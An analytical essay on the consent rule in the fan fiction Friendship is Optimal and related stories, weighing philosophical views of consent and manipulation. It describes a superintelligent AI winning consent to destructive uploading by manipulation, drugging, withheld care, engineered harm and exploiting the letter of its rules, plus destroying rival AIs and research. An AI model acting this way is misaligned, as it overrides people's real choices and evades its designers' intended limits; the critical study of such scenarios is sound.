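# Consent won by a superintelligent persuader in upload fiction

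## The consent rule in Friendship is Optimal

*Friendship is Optimal* is a science fiction story published online in late 2012 by a writer using the pen name Iceman. It is fan fiction about an online game based on the animated series *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. The central character, CelestAI, is an artificial intelligence far cleverer than any human. She learns to copy human minds into a computer, a process that destroys the body and that science fiction usually calls uploading. She is built with a limit, here called the consent rule, that forbids her to upload people or alter their minds until they have said or written that they agree. She is persuasive enough that almost everyone on Earth eventually does.

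Readers have argued ever since about what that agreement is worth. Iceman allowed other authors to write in the same setting, known as the Optimalverse, and several returned to this question, which is an extreme version of an old one. In law, medicine and ordinary morality, consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, on the assumption that whoever asks for consent cannot simply produce it.

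### The story

The fullest summary of the plot is TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, a wiki page that readers of the story write and edit. In the story, the toy company Hasbro wants an official online game for the show's unexpected new audience and hires Hofvarpnir Studios to make it. Hanna, who runs the studio, is among the world's leading experts on AI. She had already built an AI named Loki for an earlier game, but the studio shut Loki down when it showed signs of wanting to take over the world. For the new game, *Equestria Online*, she builds CelestAI in the likeness of the show's Princess Celestia and gives her a single drive, to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". Hanna is in a hurry because she expects somebody to build a powerful AI badly and wants a tolerable one to exist first.

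CelestAI runs the game, studies its players and then invents uploading, which the characters call emigrating to Equestria. Anyone who emigrates wakes up as a pony, free of ageing and illness, in a private world that CelestAI has arranged around their values. Many early emigrants are already dying when they upload. Healthy people follow, including those who did society's necessary and unpleasant jobs, and life gets worse for those who stay. A few decades after most of humanity has left, the last human on Earth dies. CelestAI then turns the planet into computing hardware, then the Milky Way and other galaxies.

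Readers disagree about whether this is a happy ending. The essay *MLP*, on Gwern's website, reports that about half saw a utopia and half a horrifying dystopia, and that a typical reaction was that Equestria would be hell but still better than the present world. *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a TV Tropes companion page for subjective reactions, lists the story among works whose fans missed the point, because some readers needed to be told that it was cosmic horror and not wish fulfillment.

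In his launch announcement, which appears on the page of LessWrong posts headed *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016), Iceman calls the story "a story about an optimizer written to 'satisfy human values through friendship and ponies.'" An optimizer here is a system that pushes the world towards whatever its goal describes. LessWrong is a forum where people discuss rationality and the risks of AI, and its members helped to edit the story. According to TV Tropes, Iceman wrote it partly to draw more attention to AI research and safety. That report is second-hand, but it is consistent with the launch announcement.

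Iceman has since moved away from some of the theory that surrounded the story, though he remains proud of the story itself. In a 2023 post, *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, he rejects the idea that training a neural network would create a hidden inner agent with goals different from the ones its trainers set. He argues that the usual training method adjusts the whole network at once, and he sees no reason to expect such an agent except beliefs left over from an earlier era. His objection does not apply to CelestAI, who has no hidden goal. She follows the goal and limits exactly as Hanna wrote them, so any flaw in the consent rule is in the rule itself.

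### What the rule requires and what it leaves out

Most discussion of the rule relies on paraphrase, and the most detailed paraphrase is on TV Tropes. CelestAI must have a person's verbal or written consent before uploading them or altering their mind. For alterations, the wiki's contributors add that the person must want the change "at their fundamental level". She may not coerce anyone into uploading. Hanna's programming defines coercion, and CelestAI is bound by the wording of her restrictions, not their spirit.

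These limits constrain what she does. She never uploads the last man on Earth, because he never agrees to it. She does persuade Lars, a Hofvarpnir employee, to emigrate, and he spends a miserable first month as a pony. She could have edited his brain during that month so that he enjoyed it, but she makes the edit only when he asks. An AI with the same goal and no consent rule would presumably have uploaded both men on the first day.

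Still, the rule has large omissions. It does not require people to be informed or in a sound state of mind when they agree. Someone who repeats the right words has consented, however little they understand of what will follow. CelestAI gets Lars drunk before she asks him, and TV Tropes observes that most legal and ethical systems would not count the result as consent. TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal* points out that she also accepts a yes given in anger or frustration as readily as any other.

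The same contributors notice that CelestAI never stops asking. She can ask again after a refusal, but an agreement is permanent because uploading destroys the body. This asymmetry helps her a great deal. Suppose a man is firmly against uploading and has a 1 percent chance of giving in on any given day, whatever happened the day before. The chance that he holds out for a whole year is 0.99^365, or about 2.5 percent. CelestAI would not need to be especially persuasive to get his consent, because she is immortal and can keep asking.

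Another gap in the ban on coercion is that it covers only what she does to a person directly. She is free to rearrange the world around that person until uploading looks like the best option left. When Lars objects that this amounts to coercion, she answers that it does not under the definition in her programming. She also has no duty to make refusal bearable. According to TV Tropes, she lets one man die without medical help, which the site's contributors explain as part of her strategy for getting him to agree. Each person who emigrates also leaves the outside world a little emptier for the rest, so the choice a late refuser faces between Equestria and a collapsing civilisation is partly the result of all the earlier agreements.

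It is less clear how much a single yes covers. CelestAI adjusts people's brains during the upload so that new ponies can walk at once, know the right social gestures and find other ponies attractive. Yet she waits for a separate request before making Lars like his new life. TV Tropes does not explain which changes come with uploading and which need their own permission. The condition about wanting something "at their fundamental level" does not help much either, since only CelestAI can inspect a person's fundamental wants, and she has an interest in the answer.

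The rule protects only those who meet the definition of "human" that Hanna programmed. CelestAI finds one six-limbed alien species whose brains are enough like ours to qualify, and she persuades its members to upload. Other intelligent aliens fall outside the definition, so she doesn't need their consent. She kills them and uses their worlds for material, as she does with every animal on Earth. Iceman says she values the ponies she creates as company for the emigrants as much as humans, but she designs them to be content with that purpose.

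A forum post also titled *Friendship is Optimal*, written for followers of the Eldraeverse, another science fiction setting, calls the story a perfect example of what happens when the designer of a godlike AI gets only "the tiniest, most minuscule bit" wrong. That seems right about the definition of "human", where a few more lines of specification might have saved several civilisations, but it is harder to accept about consent. A more careful designer could require the person to be sober, pass a test on the facts and wait a month before signing, but nothing in the story suggests that CelestAI would find it difficult to obtain consent under those conditions.

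### Why the rule raises a puzzle

Consent usually works as a safeguard because the asker does not control the answer. A surgeon may argue for an operation, but the patient can refuse, and patients who do not want the operation refuse more often than those who do. The surgeon's conduct therefore tracks what patients want.

CelestAI's rule has the same form, but her abilities take away what makes such a rule work, because she can bring about the consent it requires. Her goal is to satisfy human values. She can do that far more completely for a mind inside her computer than for one outside it, so she wants every human to upload. The rule forbids her to upload a person until that person says a certain sentence. A system that pursues its goal by any available means will treat getting the sentence as another task, like securing a power supply or a building permit. According to TV Tropes, she can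 arrange events so that almost anyone would agree, no matter how reluctant they would otherwise be.

The better the persuader, the less we can learn about a person from their answer. Suppose that out of a hundred people, fifty would welcome uploading if they understood it fully and fifty would not. A clumsy human recruiter gets a yes from forty of the first group and five of the second. Forty of his forty-five recruits (89 percent) would welcome uploading, so a yes to him is decent evidence that a person would. CelestAI gets a yes from all fifty of the first group and forty-nine of the second. Only about half of her recruits would welcome uploading, roughly the same share as in the whole hundred, so a yes to her is almost no evidence.

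That would settle the matter if consent were only evidence of what is good for people or what they deep down want. Many philosophers think it is also an exercise of authority, which can be valid even when it is poor evidence of anything. If I foolishly sell my house to a buyer who charmed me, the sale normally stands, because the buyer needed my permission and nobody has to show that it reflected my true interests. An agreement won by CelestAI therefore raises two questions that are easy to confuse, whether it gives an onlooker any reason to think that uploading suits the person and whether it gives her permission. A reader can consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second, and much of the quarrel over the story comes from people answering different questions.

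### Terms, and the three main answers

Consent is agreement that makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. For example, a neighbour who drives off in your car is stealing it unless you agreed to lend it to him. Doctors and researchers use a stricter standard, informed consent, and CelestAI's rule is much looser than theirs. Informed consent requires that the person be competent, have been told the relevant facts and understand them, and not be under someone else's control.

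Persuasion means changing what someone believes or chooses by giving them reasons they can weigh, as when a friend talks you out of buying a house by showing you the surveyor's report on the damp. Manipulation is influence by means other than force or plain reason-giving, such as exploiting a weakness or a false impression, as when an estate agent invents a rival bidder to sway a buyer. Philosophers disagree about how to define it exactly, partly because of cases like CelestAI's. Coercion is getting agreement by making refusal unacceptably bad, typically with a threat, as when a manager tells a foreign employee to accept a pay cut or lose the job her visa depends on.

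CelestAI uses the first two freely. She never uses the third as her programming defines it, although several things she does to the people around her would seem close to it in the ordinary sense of the word.

Readers and philosophers hold three main views about what agreement is worth under these conditions. Some say it counts, because an adult who agrees without being threatened has made their own decision, however clever the persuader. Others say it means nothing, because CelestAI could have got a yes from almost anyone, which makes the agreement her doing rather than the person's. A third group judges each agreement by how she got it, so a yes won with true and relevant reasons may stand, but one won with drink or by exploiting someone's loneliness does not.

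## How people are brought to agree in the stories

To judge each agreement by how CelestAI got it, readers need to know what she did, what the person knew and what they said. Iceman shows several people agreeing and one who never does. Two later stories by other writers each follow one reluctant person throughout. In *Caelum Est Conterrens*, by Chatoyance, a woman questions CelestAI at length before deciding, and in Defoloce's *Always Say No*, a man keeps refusing while he helps others upload.

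Each author writes a slightly different CelestAI, and Iceman seems to have been content with that. In the comments under Chatoyance's story, a reader worried that Chatoyance would change CelestAI's personality to fit the plot. Another commenter, who mentions writing *Friendship is Optimal* and so is presumably Iceman, did not mind a different speaking voice as long as CelestAI "follows her programming to its logical conclusion". The same commenter accepted as entirely fair the criticism that CelestAI talks to all the characters in the original in much the same way, when she would adapt to each of them. In Iceman's own scenes, then, CelestAI tailors what she offers more than how she speaks.

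### David

David is lonely and unlucky in dating. In *Equestria Online* he stands up for a mare named Butterscotch when other ponies bully her, and the two begin a romance. CelestAI designs the inhabitants of each player's world for that player's benefit, and Butterscotch is one of them. She doesn't yet have a full mind of her own. According to TV Tropes, she becomes "real" only after David has uploaded, when CelestAI gives her a separate neural network. CelestAI also edits her past at that point, keeping most of it but removing the constant bullying that had given David the chance to rescue her.

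CelestAI plays on David's failures with women to persuade him to emigrate. She tells him that in college dating the top 70 percent of attractive women chase the top 30 percent of men, whom she calls "alpha bad boys". If we take her figures literally and assume equal numbers of men and women, each of these men has more than two women after him, while the rest have fewer than one interested woman for every two men. She leaves David to work out which group he is in. She says he has been lied to all his life about girls wanting a nice, sweet guy, and that he is depressed because he has only recently realised it.

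Iceman leaves open whether the persuader's claims are true. They work on David because they confirm something he already half believes, and because he already has a girlfriend in Equestria, which makes the alternative real to him. He is sober and nobody threatens him when he agrees to upload. He wakes up as a unicorn named Light Sparks, in a private world with about twenty mares for every stallion.

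### Lars

Lars cares about money and status and thinks the ponies are too girly. According to TV Tropes, he is in the story to show how an average person with those concerns could end up uploading.

CelestAI starts working on Lars long before she asks him for anything. He is extremely critical of the deal she negotiates with Hasbro to let customers emigrate, but he goes along with it because he stands to make a lot of money and can take all the credit for the idea. People who deal with her often believe they are winning while they do what she wants. The deal makes Lars rich, but every customer who emigrates leaves less for him to buy in the outside world. He ends up complaining that there is no point in having all this money if he can't spend it on making himself happy.

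Eventually CelestAI forces Lars to come and talk to her at an Equestria Experience centre, a shop where people can visit the game's world in virtual reality or leave for it permanently. At the centre, an enraged restaurant owner uses a frying pan to smash a statue and then to threaten Lars. CelestAI infuriates Lars further by calling him by his pony name, Hoppy Times, and as they talk in virtual reality, smoke comes out of his ears. He also accuses her of coercing people, so he understands quite well what she is doing.

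She then gives him a virtual beer. It should have no effect, but it makes him drunk. TV Tropes' contributors take the scene to suggest that she has injected a large amount of alcohol into his blood. He agrees while drunk, having had only one drink as far as he can tell.

Lars is one of the best-informed characters who consent in the original story, and also one of the least sober. He had worked for the company that built CelestAI, made money from the emigration business, and told her directly what he thought of it.

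### Rachel, the programmers and Hanna

Rachel, a young girl whose mother abuses her, runs away to an Equestria Experience centre and becomes a pegasus filly named Almond Tart. The consent rule makes no exception for children. Rachel needs little persuasion because she already has an urgent reason to leave home, and the centre is somewhere she can go. CelestAI offers her a way out of a danger that CelestAI did not cause, as with the many early emigrants who are terminally ill.

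CelestAI has her own reason for wanting the AI researchers to agree. She discovers that other people are trying to build AI systems, some of them using Hanna's published research. One depressed programmer has accidentally made an AI that is about to release a synthetic plague, which would freeze every human face into something resembling a smile. CelestAI destroys that AI, then breaks into every website she can find that hosts Hanna's research and deletes the copies.

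The programmers still have their knowledge, so CelestAI persuades as many of them as she can to emigrate. A programmer who accepts gets a life arranged around his own values and can no longer build a rival to her. He could accept for the sake of that life without ever learning that she wanted to keep his knowledge from being used.

Hanna also uploads, and becomes Princess Luna, the sister of Princess Celestia in the television show. No other human knows as much about CelestAI's goal and limits, because Hanna wrote them. TV Tropes' contributors see hints that she foresaw most of what would happen and chose it as the best outcome available, because she expected a worse AI to win otherwise. If they are right, Hanna is the clearest example in the original story of someone who agrees with a good understanding of the consequences, although the same contributors think she did not quite realise what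 a fully autonomous AI would lead to.

### The emptying world and the last man

Iceman mostly lets the reader infer how bad life gets in the emptying world, but Defoloce sets his whole story there. By then about 55,000 humans are left on Earth, and CelestAI predicts that uploads and deaths will reduce that to about 50,000 by the end of the year. Most cities are deserted. Seattle comes closest to an exception, although somebody has set off a ten-kiloton nuclear weapon there. The survivors live by scavenging.

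CelestAI has a great deal of control over how hard this life is. In Defoloce's story, according to TV Tropes, she can direct the remaining power grids and water supplies, and she knows where to find food and equipment, sometimes from the memories of people who have uploaded. She uses this to help the man who works for her.

CelestAI also changes circumstances on a political scale. In another Optimalverse story, *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat*, she leaks the location of one of her older server farms to an anti-AI group, knowing they will destroy it. The public believes the attack has killed a huge number of uploaded people, and support grows for a law she wants, the PON-E act. The wreckage also reassures people, because its hardware was only two or three years ahead of human designs. Anyone who then decides whether to emigrate does so under a law she helped bring about and with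 an idea of her abilities that she helped shape.

None of this works on the last man on Earth, who dies without uploading despite having had decades to hear her arguments and watch everyone else go. TV Tropes' contributors identify him as her only failure of persuasion and add that it hardly troubles her.

TV Tropes' contributors defend her decision to let one holdout die without medical help as the optimal strategy under game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. They are presumably judging her policy as a whole. If she treated every sick person who refused to upload, they would lose little by refusing, and many would hold out for years. If the only treatment she offers is uploading, nearly all of them will accept it, and she will lose the few who would rather die. That policy would serve her goal better, even though this man dies.

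### Síofra, who asks questions first

Síofra Aisling, the heroine of *Caelum Est Conterrens*, is forty-six and lives in Berlin. She hates her job and can't stand her coworkers. The questions in the story's blurb are whether she can understand what permanent emigration means and whether she can trust the AI that offers it.

Síofra comes to the decision to upload gradually, through the game *Equestria Online*. When she first plays it on her PonyPad, the tablet sold for the game, it greets her by name and correctly pronounces it, although it is an Irish name that most strangers would get wrong. This unsettled one reader who commented on the early chapters. Another saw nothing odd in it, because people who start a new game want to be entertained and willingly accept what it does. As Síofra becomes absorbed in the game, ramen covers her kitchen counters and she does badly at work, but a third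 reader could not tell whether the game had caused this or her life had always been like that. At one point CelestAI tells her to go to bed, which a commenter described as "So manipulative and not".

After a long struggle over whether to upload, Síofra walks to the Equestria Experience centre and does so. In the chapter after her decision, Chatoyance has her wake up as a pony named Lavender Rhapsody, unable to remember agreeing. Her last clear memory is of passing the plastic statue outside the centre. She also faintly remembers something about having no money.

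CelestAI explains that people seldom remember the last few minutes before an upload, because the brain has no time to store them properly. She cannot tell Lavender what Síofra was thinking, since she was not yet connected to her mind, but she describes what she observed. Síofra sat still for a while, lay back and took several deep breaths. Her heart rate was high, but she didn't clutch the arms of the chair as some people do, and she stated her wish to emigrate "in a clear and firm voice". Just before this account, Lavender had asked whether Síofra said anything, and CelestAI had answered that she had not. The two answers are consistent if Lavender was asking about anything beyond the formal statement. Lavender does not press the point, and CelestAI's account is her only evidence of what happened in the chair.

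The conversation also shows that, at least in this version, CelestAI can't read a human mind from outside, though she monitors every thought of every pony in Equestria. She had to win Síofra over using what any very observant person could have noticed, such as what Síofra said, how she played and how she reacted.

Despite her questions, Síofra did not know everything she was agreeing to. She is surprised that she can move her new body without practice and that ponies have children. Food tastes far stronger than it did, because CelestAI has restored the senses of taste and smell that humans lose as they grow up.

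Chatoyance tells the reader more about the upload than she tells Lavender. It takes about ten hours. CelestAI throws away the part of the recorded pattern that is common to all humans, which is most of it, and runs what is particular to Síofra on an improved version of the common part. CelestAI also repairs the damage from tiny strokes and a childhood bicycle accident. She freezes the empty body, shatters it into powder and uses the powder in compost that goes on sale.

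That night Lavender asks whether she is still herself. In reply, CelestAI asks for her present name, her old name and whether she remembers her life, then tells her that she has answered her own question. Lavender is convinced and feels ashamed of having made so much fuss.

### Greg, who keeps refusing

Greg, the hero of *Always Say No*, is a former American soldier who escorts people to the centres when they are willing to upload but cannot get there by themselves. He won't upload, because he thinks Equestria is an amusement park where nothing he does could make a difference. "Out here, I can still matter", he tells CelestAI. He is inconsistent, though, since he suggests that she kills people by uploading them but also believes that he saves lives by bringing them to her.

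In Defoloce's story, CelestAI tries one approach after another on Greg. When he asks her to be blunter, she replies that he values bluntness more than she had calculated and that she will use fewer euphemisms with him. She lets him watch his uploaded parents talking inside Equestria. They happen to be talking about him. Greg finds the timing too convenient and decides she faked the scene. TV Tropes' contributors think it could easily have been real, and Defoloce never settles the matter. At another point, CelestAI seems to drop persuasion and threatens and berates him.

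She then takes away Greg's reason for staying by telling him she no longer needs him and refusing to give him any more missions. Without her guidance he can't find anyone to rescue, and he starts drinking heavily. She also tries to get him infected with a disease, but fails.

CelestAI repeatedly warns Greg that his final mission will kill him, and he accepts it anyway. He loses an arm, part of a leg and the sight of one eye in an explosion she could have spared him, and he will bleed to death unless he uploads. A robot in the shape of Fluttershy, a pony from the show, offers him one more chance. Defoloce ends the chapter there and doesn't reveal until two chapters later that Greg said yes. In Equestria, CelestAI admits to Greg how far she went to get him. He eats his first decent breakfast in years and bursts into tears.

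The people Greg rescues decide to upload in different circumstances. The first, Peter Combs, has nearly drunk himself to death when Greg finds him. Lydia, a little girl, is close to death as Greg carries her to safety with a pack of feral dogs chasing them. Several others upload because they would not survive their injuries otherwise. CelestAI also installs an Equestria Experience centre inside one of army general Hugo Pelwicz's bunkers and persuades his soldiers, who upload in front of him.

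CelestAI deals more roughly with Red Pearl, an escaped convict who lives on an abandoned college campus full of traps. CelestAI sends her a photograph of Greg wearing almost nothing, which Red Pearl likes very much, but does not mention that he carries a pistol. Greg mortally wounds her. He and CelestAI then play good cop and bad cop to get her to go with him to a centre, and she feels betrayed when she realises they have been working together. CelestAI does not need such people to be sincere when they consent, saying, "For my purposes, intent and consent need not be congruent."

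### When nobody asks, and when the deadline is real

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, published online in 2002, an AI called Prime Intellect remakes the universe without asking for anyone's consent. Its builder, Lawrence, designs it to follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids it to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey humans unless that would break the First. Prime Intellect discovers how to control matter directly and starts curing the sick. Soon afterwards it replaces the physical universe with a simulated one in which everybody is immortal and can have almost anything they ask for.

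Caroline Hubert, who was very old and dying, becomes young again and comes to hate her new existence. She spends centuries arranging violent deaths for herself, and Prime Intellect brings her back every time. It cannot obey an order to let her stay dead, because the First Law outranks the Second. CelestAI might have flattered Caroline, found her a companion or waited for a weak moment, but Prime Intellect does none of this because it has no use for her agreement. Prime Intellect exists to prevent harm and CelestAI to satisfy values, but both move humanity into a simulation.

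In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), the persuaders ask for consent under a deadline they did not create. Late in the thirtieth century, most descendants of humanity live as software in communities called polises, while a minority known as fleshers keep biological bodies on Earth. Two polis citizens, Yatima and Inoshiro, learn that two distant neutron stars are about to collide and that the radiation will reach Earth within days and wreck its atmosphere. Yatima and Inoshiro borrow robot bodies, travel to Atlanta and offer to upload anyone who wants it.

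Many of the fleshers don't believe Yatima and Inoshiro. They suspect a trick to get everyone into the polises, which is reasonable when strangers announce that the world is ending and offer the only way out. The two are telling the truth, but they aren't especially persuasive, and they will not upload people by force. Many fleshers refuse. The radiation arrives as predicted and leaves the survivors on a dying planet. Orlando Venetti, a flesher who had befriended the pair on an earlier visit, uploads only after the disaster. By then, like Greg after the explosion, he will die if he stays. But CelestAI let Greg be blown up to put him in that position, whereas no one in the polises could control when the stars collided.

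### The methods

CelestAI usually combines several methods. With Lars she uses money, a changed world, a drink and a lot of waiting. The table sorts her methods by type and lists the cases where each is easiest to see.

| Method | What CelestAI does | Clearest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored argument | Picks the reasons and the manner that suit one listener | Dating statistics for David; money and credit for Lars; blunter language for Greg |
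| Selective truth | Leaves out a fact that matters, or lets people draw a false conclusion | Greg's pistol, which she does not mention to Red Pearl; the old server farm, which makes her seem weaker than she is |
| Made-to-order companionship | Provides someone to love who exists only in her world | Butterscotch, for David |
| Impaired judgment | Asks when the person is in no state to think clearly, sometimes after causing that state | Lars, drunk on one beer; Red Pearl, mortally wounded; Greg, bleeding to death |
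| Changed circumstances | Makes life outside worse or the alternatives fewer, or lets this happen | Lars's worthless money; Greg's cancelled missions and the explosion; the sick man she does not treat |
| Patience | Keeps asking for as long as the person lives | Greg, who gives in; the last man, who never does |

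## The view that the agreement counts

Síofra takes many chapters to decide whether to upload, but her author, Chatoyance, told readers in the comments on *My Recent Polish MLP Magazine Interview!* (2016) that if the Optimalverse existed today, "I would emigrate. No question."

Readers who count such a yes as consent need not believe that CelestAI is candid or disinterested. They claim only that an adult heard an offer, could have refused it, and chose to accept, and that permission has never required more than this. Four arguments support this view, and the one about predictability takes the longest to test.

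### A veto that CelestAI cannot override

CelestAI wants every human in Equestria and has the power to take them, yet she never uploads anyone who still refuses. The last man on Earth kept his body until he died, and Greg refused for most of a story while working for her. Prime Intellect gave nobody the chance to refuse. Even ordinary governments give people less say than CelestAI does over some large changes in their lives. A state can build a road through a farm and conscript the farmer's son without the consent of either.

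A defender can add that a veto protects people against other people's decisions and was never meant to stop them from changing their own minds. When a jury must be unanimous, one juror can block a conviction, but if he changes his mind after the other eleven argue with him for two days, the verdict is still unanimous.

The veto also gives CelestAI a reason to treat people well, since she has to offer each of them something they want. But when it is easier to make refusal unpleasant, as with the sick man she leaves untreated, the veto gives her a reason to do that instead.

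The jury comparison also fails because CelestAI can keep asking indefinitely, whereas a trial ends. Suppose a woman is certain at forty that she never wants to upload, but fears that she will weaken when she is eighty and alone. She has no way to make her refusal final, because the rule protects whatever she wants when CelestAI next asks, and CelestAI chooses when to ask.

### A foreseen answer can still be free

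Critics often object that CelestAI knows what people will say before she asks them, but this objection is weak on its own. A doctor who offers antibiotics to a patient with pneumonia is almost certain that he will accept, but she still needs his answer, and it still gives her permission to treat him. People who know us well can often predict our choices because they know what we care about, and it would be strange if a choice counted for less the better it fitted the person who made it.

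Skyros wrote a scene about this in another Optimalverse story, *Friendship is Optimal: Veritas Vos Liberabit* (2015). Ryan Szilard, an AI researcher, has uploaded and become a pegasus named Mistral. In the last chapter, Princess Luna asks whether it bothers him that his new world borrows so much from the old one. Many ponies, for example, call their new airship a zeppelin, after a German count in the old world. Mistral knows that she can see everything he is about to say, but finds that he wants to say it anyway, and tells her that he is happy to be getting to know himself and others.

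One reader of the story defended an earlier decision of Ryan's in a similar way. CelestAI offers to bring back his dead wife, Amy, who was also an AI researcher, and he readily accepts. The reader thought that for two such rational people, anything except immediate acceptance would have been "massively out of character". On this view, CelestAI could predict Ryan's answer because it came so fully from his own character.

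The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a stronger version of the defence in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), though he was writing about blame. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and if Jones were about to decide against it, Black would make him decide to do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible for what he did, although he could not have avoided doing it.

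CelestAI is often in Black's position. Suppose a dying woman asks to upload on the first day the centres open. She would have faced years of persuasion if she had hesitated, but she didn't, and it is hard to see why speeches that CelestAI never made should invalidate her answer. So even if CelestAI could have got a yes from anyone, it doesn't follow that every yes is worthless. This leaves open what to think of the people CelestAI did try to persuade.

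### Manipulated agents

If an answer is void because CelestAI could foresee it, that is presumably because earlier causes had already settled it. But earlier causes may settle every choice anyone makes. Philosophers called compatibilists think a choice can be free even if earlier causes settle it, and they have spent decades studying cases in which one of those causes is a clever manipulator.

Frankfurt's account, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), depends on what people want to want. He compares two drug addicts. One hates his craving and takes the drug against his wishes. The other is glad to have the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt says the second man takes the drug freely, even though he couldn't have resisted it, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

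David does well by this test because he wants to be with Butterscotch, and nothing suggests that he wishes he didn't. Lars does badly because drinking leads him to give the consent he had been resisting while sober.

But a good enough persuader could also change what people want to want. In a 2002 reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, Frankfurt accepted that a manipulator might give a man an entirely new character, and held that the man would be responsible for what he did with it. He argued that people don't choose the circumstances that form them, so it makes no difference if one of those circumstances is a manipulator.

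Alfred Mele disagrees, and gives a counterexample in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, over the years, she has come to value hard work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean hires brainwashers who secretly replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, reflects on her new values and fully endorses them. Mele thinks Ann governs her own life in this respect and Beth does not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her values and left her with ones she can't shed. So on his view, it matters how someone came to endorse a desire, as well as whether they endorse it.

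Mele's condition helps CelestAI's defenders more than one might expect. The consent rule forbids CelestAI to do to a human what the brainwashers did to Beth until that human agrees, so she mostly has to persuade people through their own thinking, as she does with David. The alcohol she gives Lars is an exception, and even friendly readers find it the hardest case to defend.

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele describes a manipulator who bypasses nothing. A goddess named Diana lives in a universe where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She wants a certain event to take place in thirty years' time. She works out that if she assembles a fertilised egg in just the right way, it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will one day think the matter over sensibly and decide to do the very thing that brings the event about. Ernie has no earlier values for Diana to override.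 If he isn't free, it is hard to say why anyone else in that universe is, since what goes on in Ernie's head is no different from what goes on in theirs. (Among CelestAI's subjects Ernie most resembles Butterscotch, whom she designed from the start.)

Derk Pereboom argues for a similar conclusion using four cases in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). In each, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the usual compatibilist tests, including Frankfurt's. In the first case, neuroscientists produce his reasoning from moment to moment by remote control. In the second, they only programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him that way as a child. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a universe where earlier causes determine everything. Most people excuse Plum in the first case. Pereboom sees no difference between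 successive cases that would justify excusing him in one and blaming him in the next, so he excuses him in all four. Michael McKenna replied in 2008 by reasoning from the fourth case back to the first. He argued that if the ordinary Plum may well be responsible, then so may the Plum whom the neuroscientists control.

Someone who thinks a yes is void only because CelestAI foresaw it has no good way to avoid concluding that every caused choice is void. CelestAI's knowledge, by itself, changes nothing in David's deliberation, just as Diana's knowledge changes nothing in Ernie's.

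But all these cases are about whether a person deserves praise or blame, or governs his own life, not whether his consent is valid. Suppose a dealer winds back the mileage on a used car. A buyer compares it with several others, thinks carefully and chooses it because he wants it most. He acts freely by Frankfurt's test, and nobody has tampered with his values, but he can still demand his money back because the dealer misled him. And a surgeon who agreed with Pereboom that nobody deserves blame would still have to ask before operating. Consent is a transaction between two parties, and misconduct by the person asking can invalidate it even when the person agreeing is as free as anyone ever is.

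### Where the doctor comparison fails

CelestAI's defenders compare her to a doctor offering antibiotics. But if the patient needs a blood transfusion and is a Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids it, the doctor predicts a refusal and the patient refuses. She must accept that refusal if he understands that he may die. Both her prediction and the outcome changed because the patient was different. When CelestAI predicts a refusal, she keeps trying other approaches until she predicts a yes, so a person with different values gets a different conversation but still agrees to upload.

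CelestAI can do this with predictions alone. Suppose a reluctant man has a 10 percent chance of agreeing to any one way of being asked, and she can think of fifty independent ways to ask him. The chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5 percent. If she can foresee his response to each, she needs to ask only once. He hears a single reasonable argument, considers it and accepts it. An observer would see nothing wrong with the conversation, but she chose that approach from the fifty because she foresaw that he would agree.

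A LessWrong commenter, Steven_Bukal, told Iceman he liked the story's repeated point that after even a casual talk with a superintelligence, you will probably be in whatever state of mind it wanted you to be in. He suggested that the story could make the point more strongly by having CelestAI contradict herself to different people. If she told David one thing and Lars the opposite, and both agreed, at least one would have been persuaded by something false, and the truth would have had little to do with why either said yes.

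Diana and CelestAI both pick an outcome and arrange for it to happen, but CelestAI's position is worse because she needs people's permission and also selects their answer. Diana never asks Ernie for permission to do anything to him. The argument from predictability therefore supports CelestAI less than her defenders want. It shows that a foreseen yes can be valid, but she both foresaw and chose most of the yeses she got.

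Some steering is harmless. A man who plans to propose marriage, for example, waits for a pleasant evening. A defender of CelestAI therefore has to say that her steering is harmless too, most obviously by pointing to the quality of her reasons.

### Reasons people could not have found themselves

Good advisers steer people too. A friend who knows that you hate getting up early might talk you out of buying a bakery, and you would thank her for raising the one point you had overlooked. CelestAI knows people better than any friend does. If uploading would suit someone, she can best show them why, and it would be odd to trust their decision less because they had the best possible advice.

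Chatoyance compares CelestAI to a parent. A good parent works hard to keep blatant evil out of a small child's life, and Chatoyance thinks Optimalverse stories show how free will can coexist with a god who does the same for everyone. A reader replied that children never learn if their parents do everything for them, so parents have to let them fail sometimes. The comparison has another weakness as a defence of consent, which is that parents do most of this without asking the child, because the child can't yet judge for himself. If CelestAI is like a parent and we are like toddlers, she may have a reason to look after us, but we also have a reason to doubt that our consent means much.

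A bigger difficulty is that CelestAI chooses reasons for their effect. The most effective reason is also the best one only if the listener is moved most by the best reasons. In Skyros's story, Ryan and Amy drift apart once both are in Equestria, and he marries someone else. One reader thought that CelestAI had known from the start that Amy's return wouldn't satisfy him, and had offered it because it would get him to upload while he was emotionally vulnerable and could still cause her trouble. The same reader credited her with letting him work out for himself afterwards what had been wrong with the marriage. If that is right, she used her superior knowledge of Ryan's values first to find an offer he could not refuse and then, after he agreed, to help him greatly. This reader also doubted that she had needed to get him fired, in a way that might have tempted him towards suicide, when she could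 have appeared on his computer and made her case.

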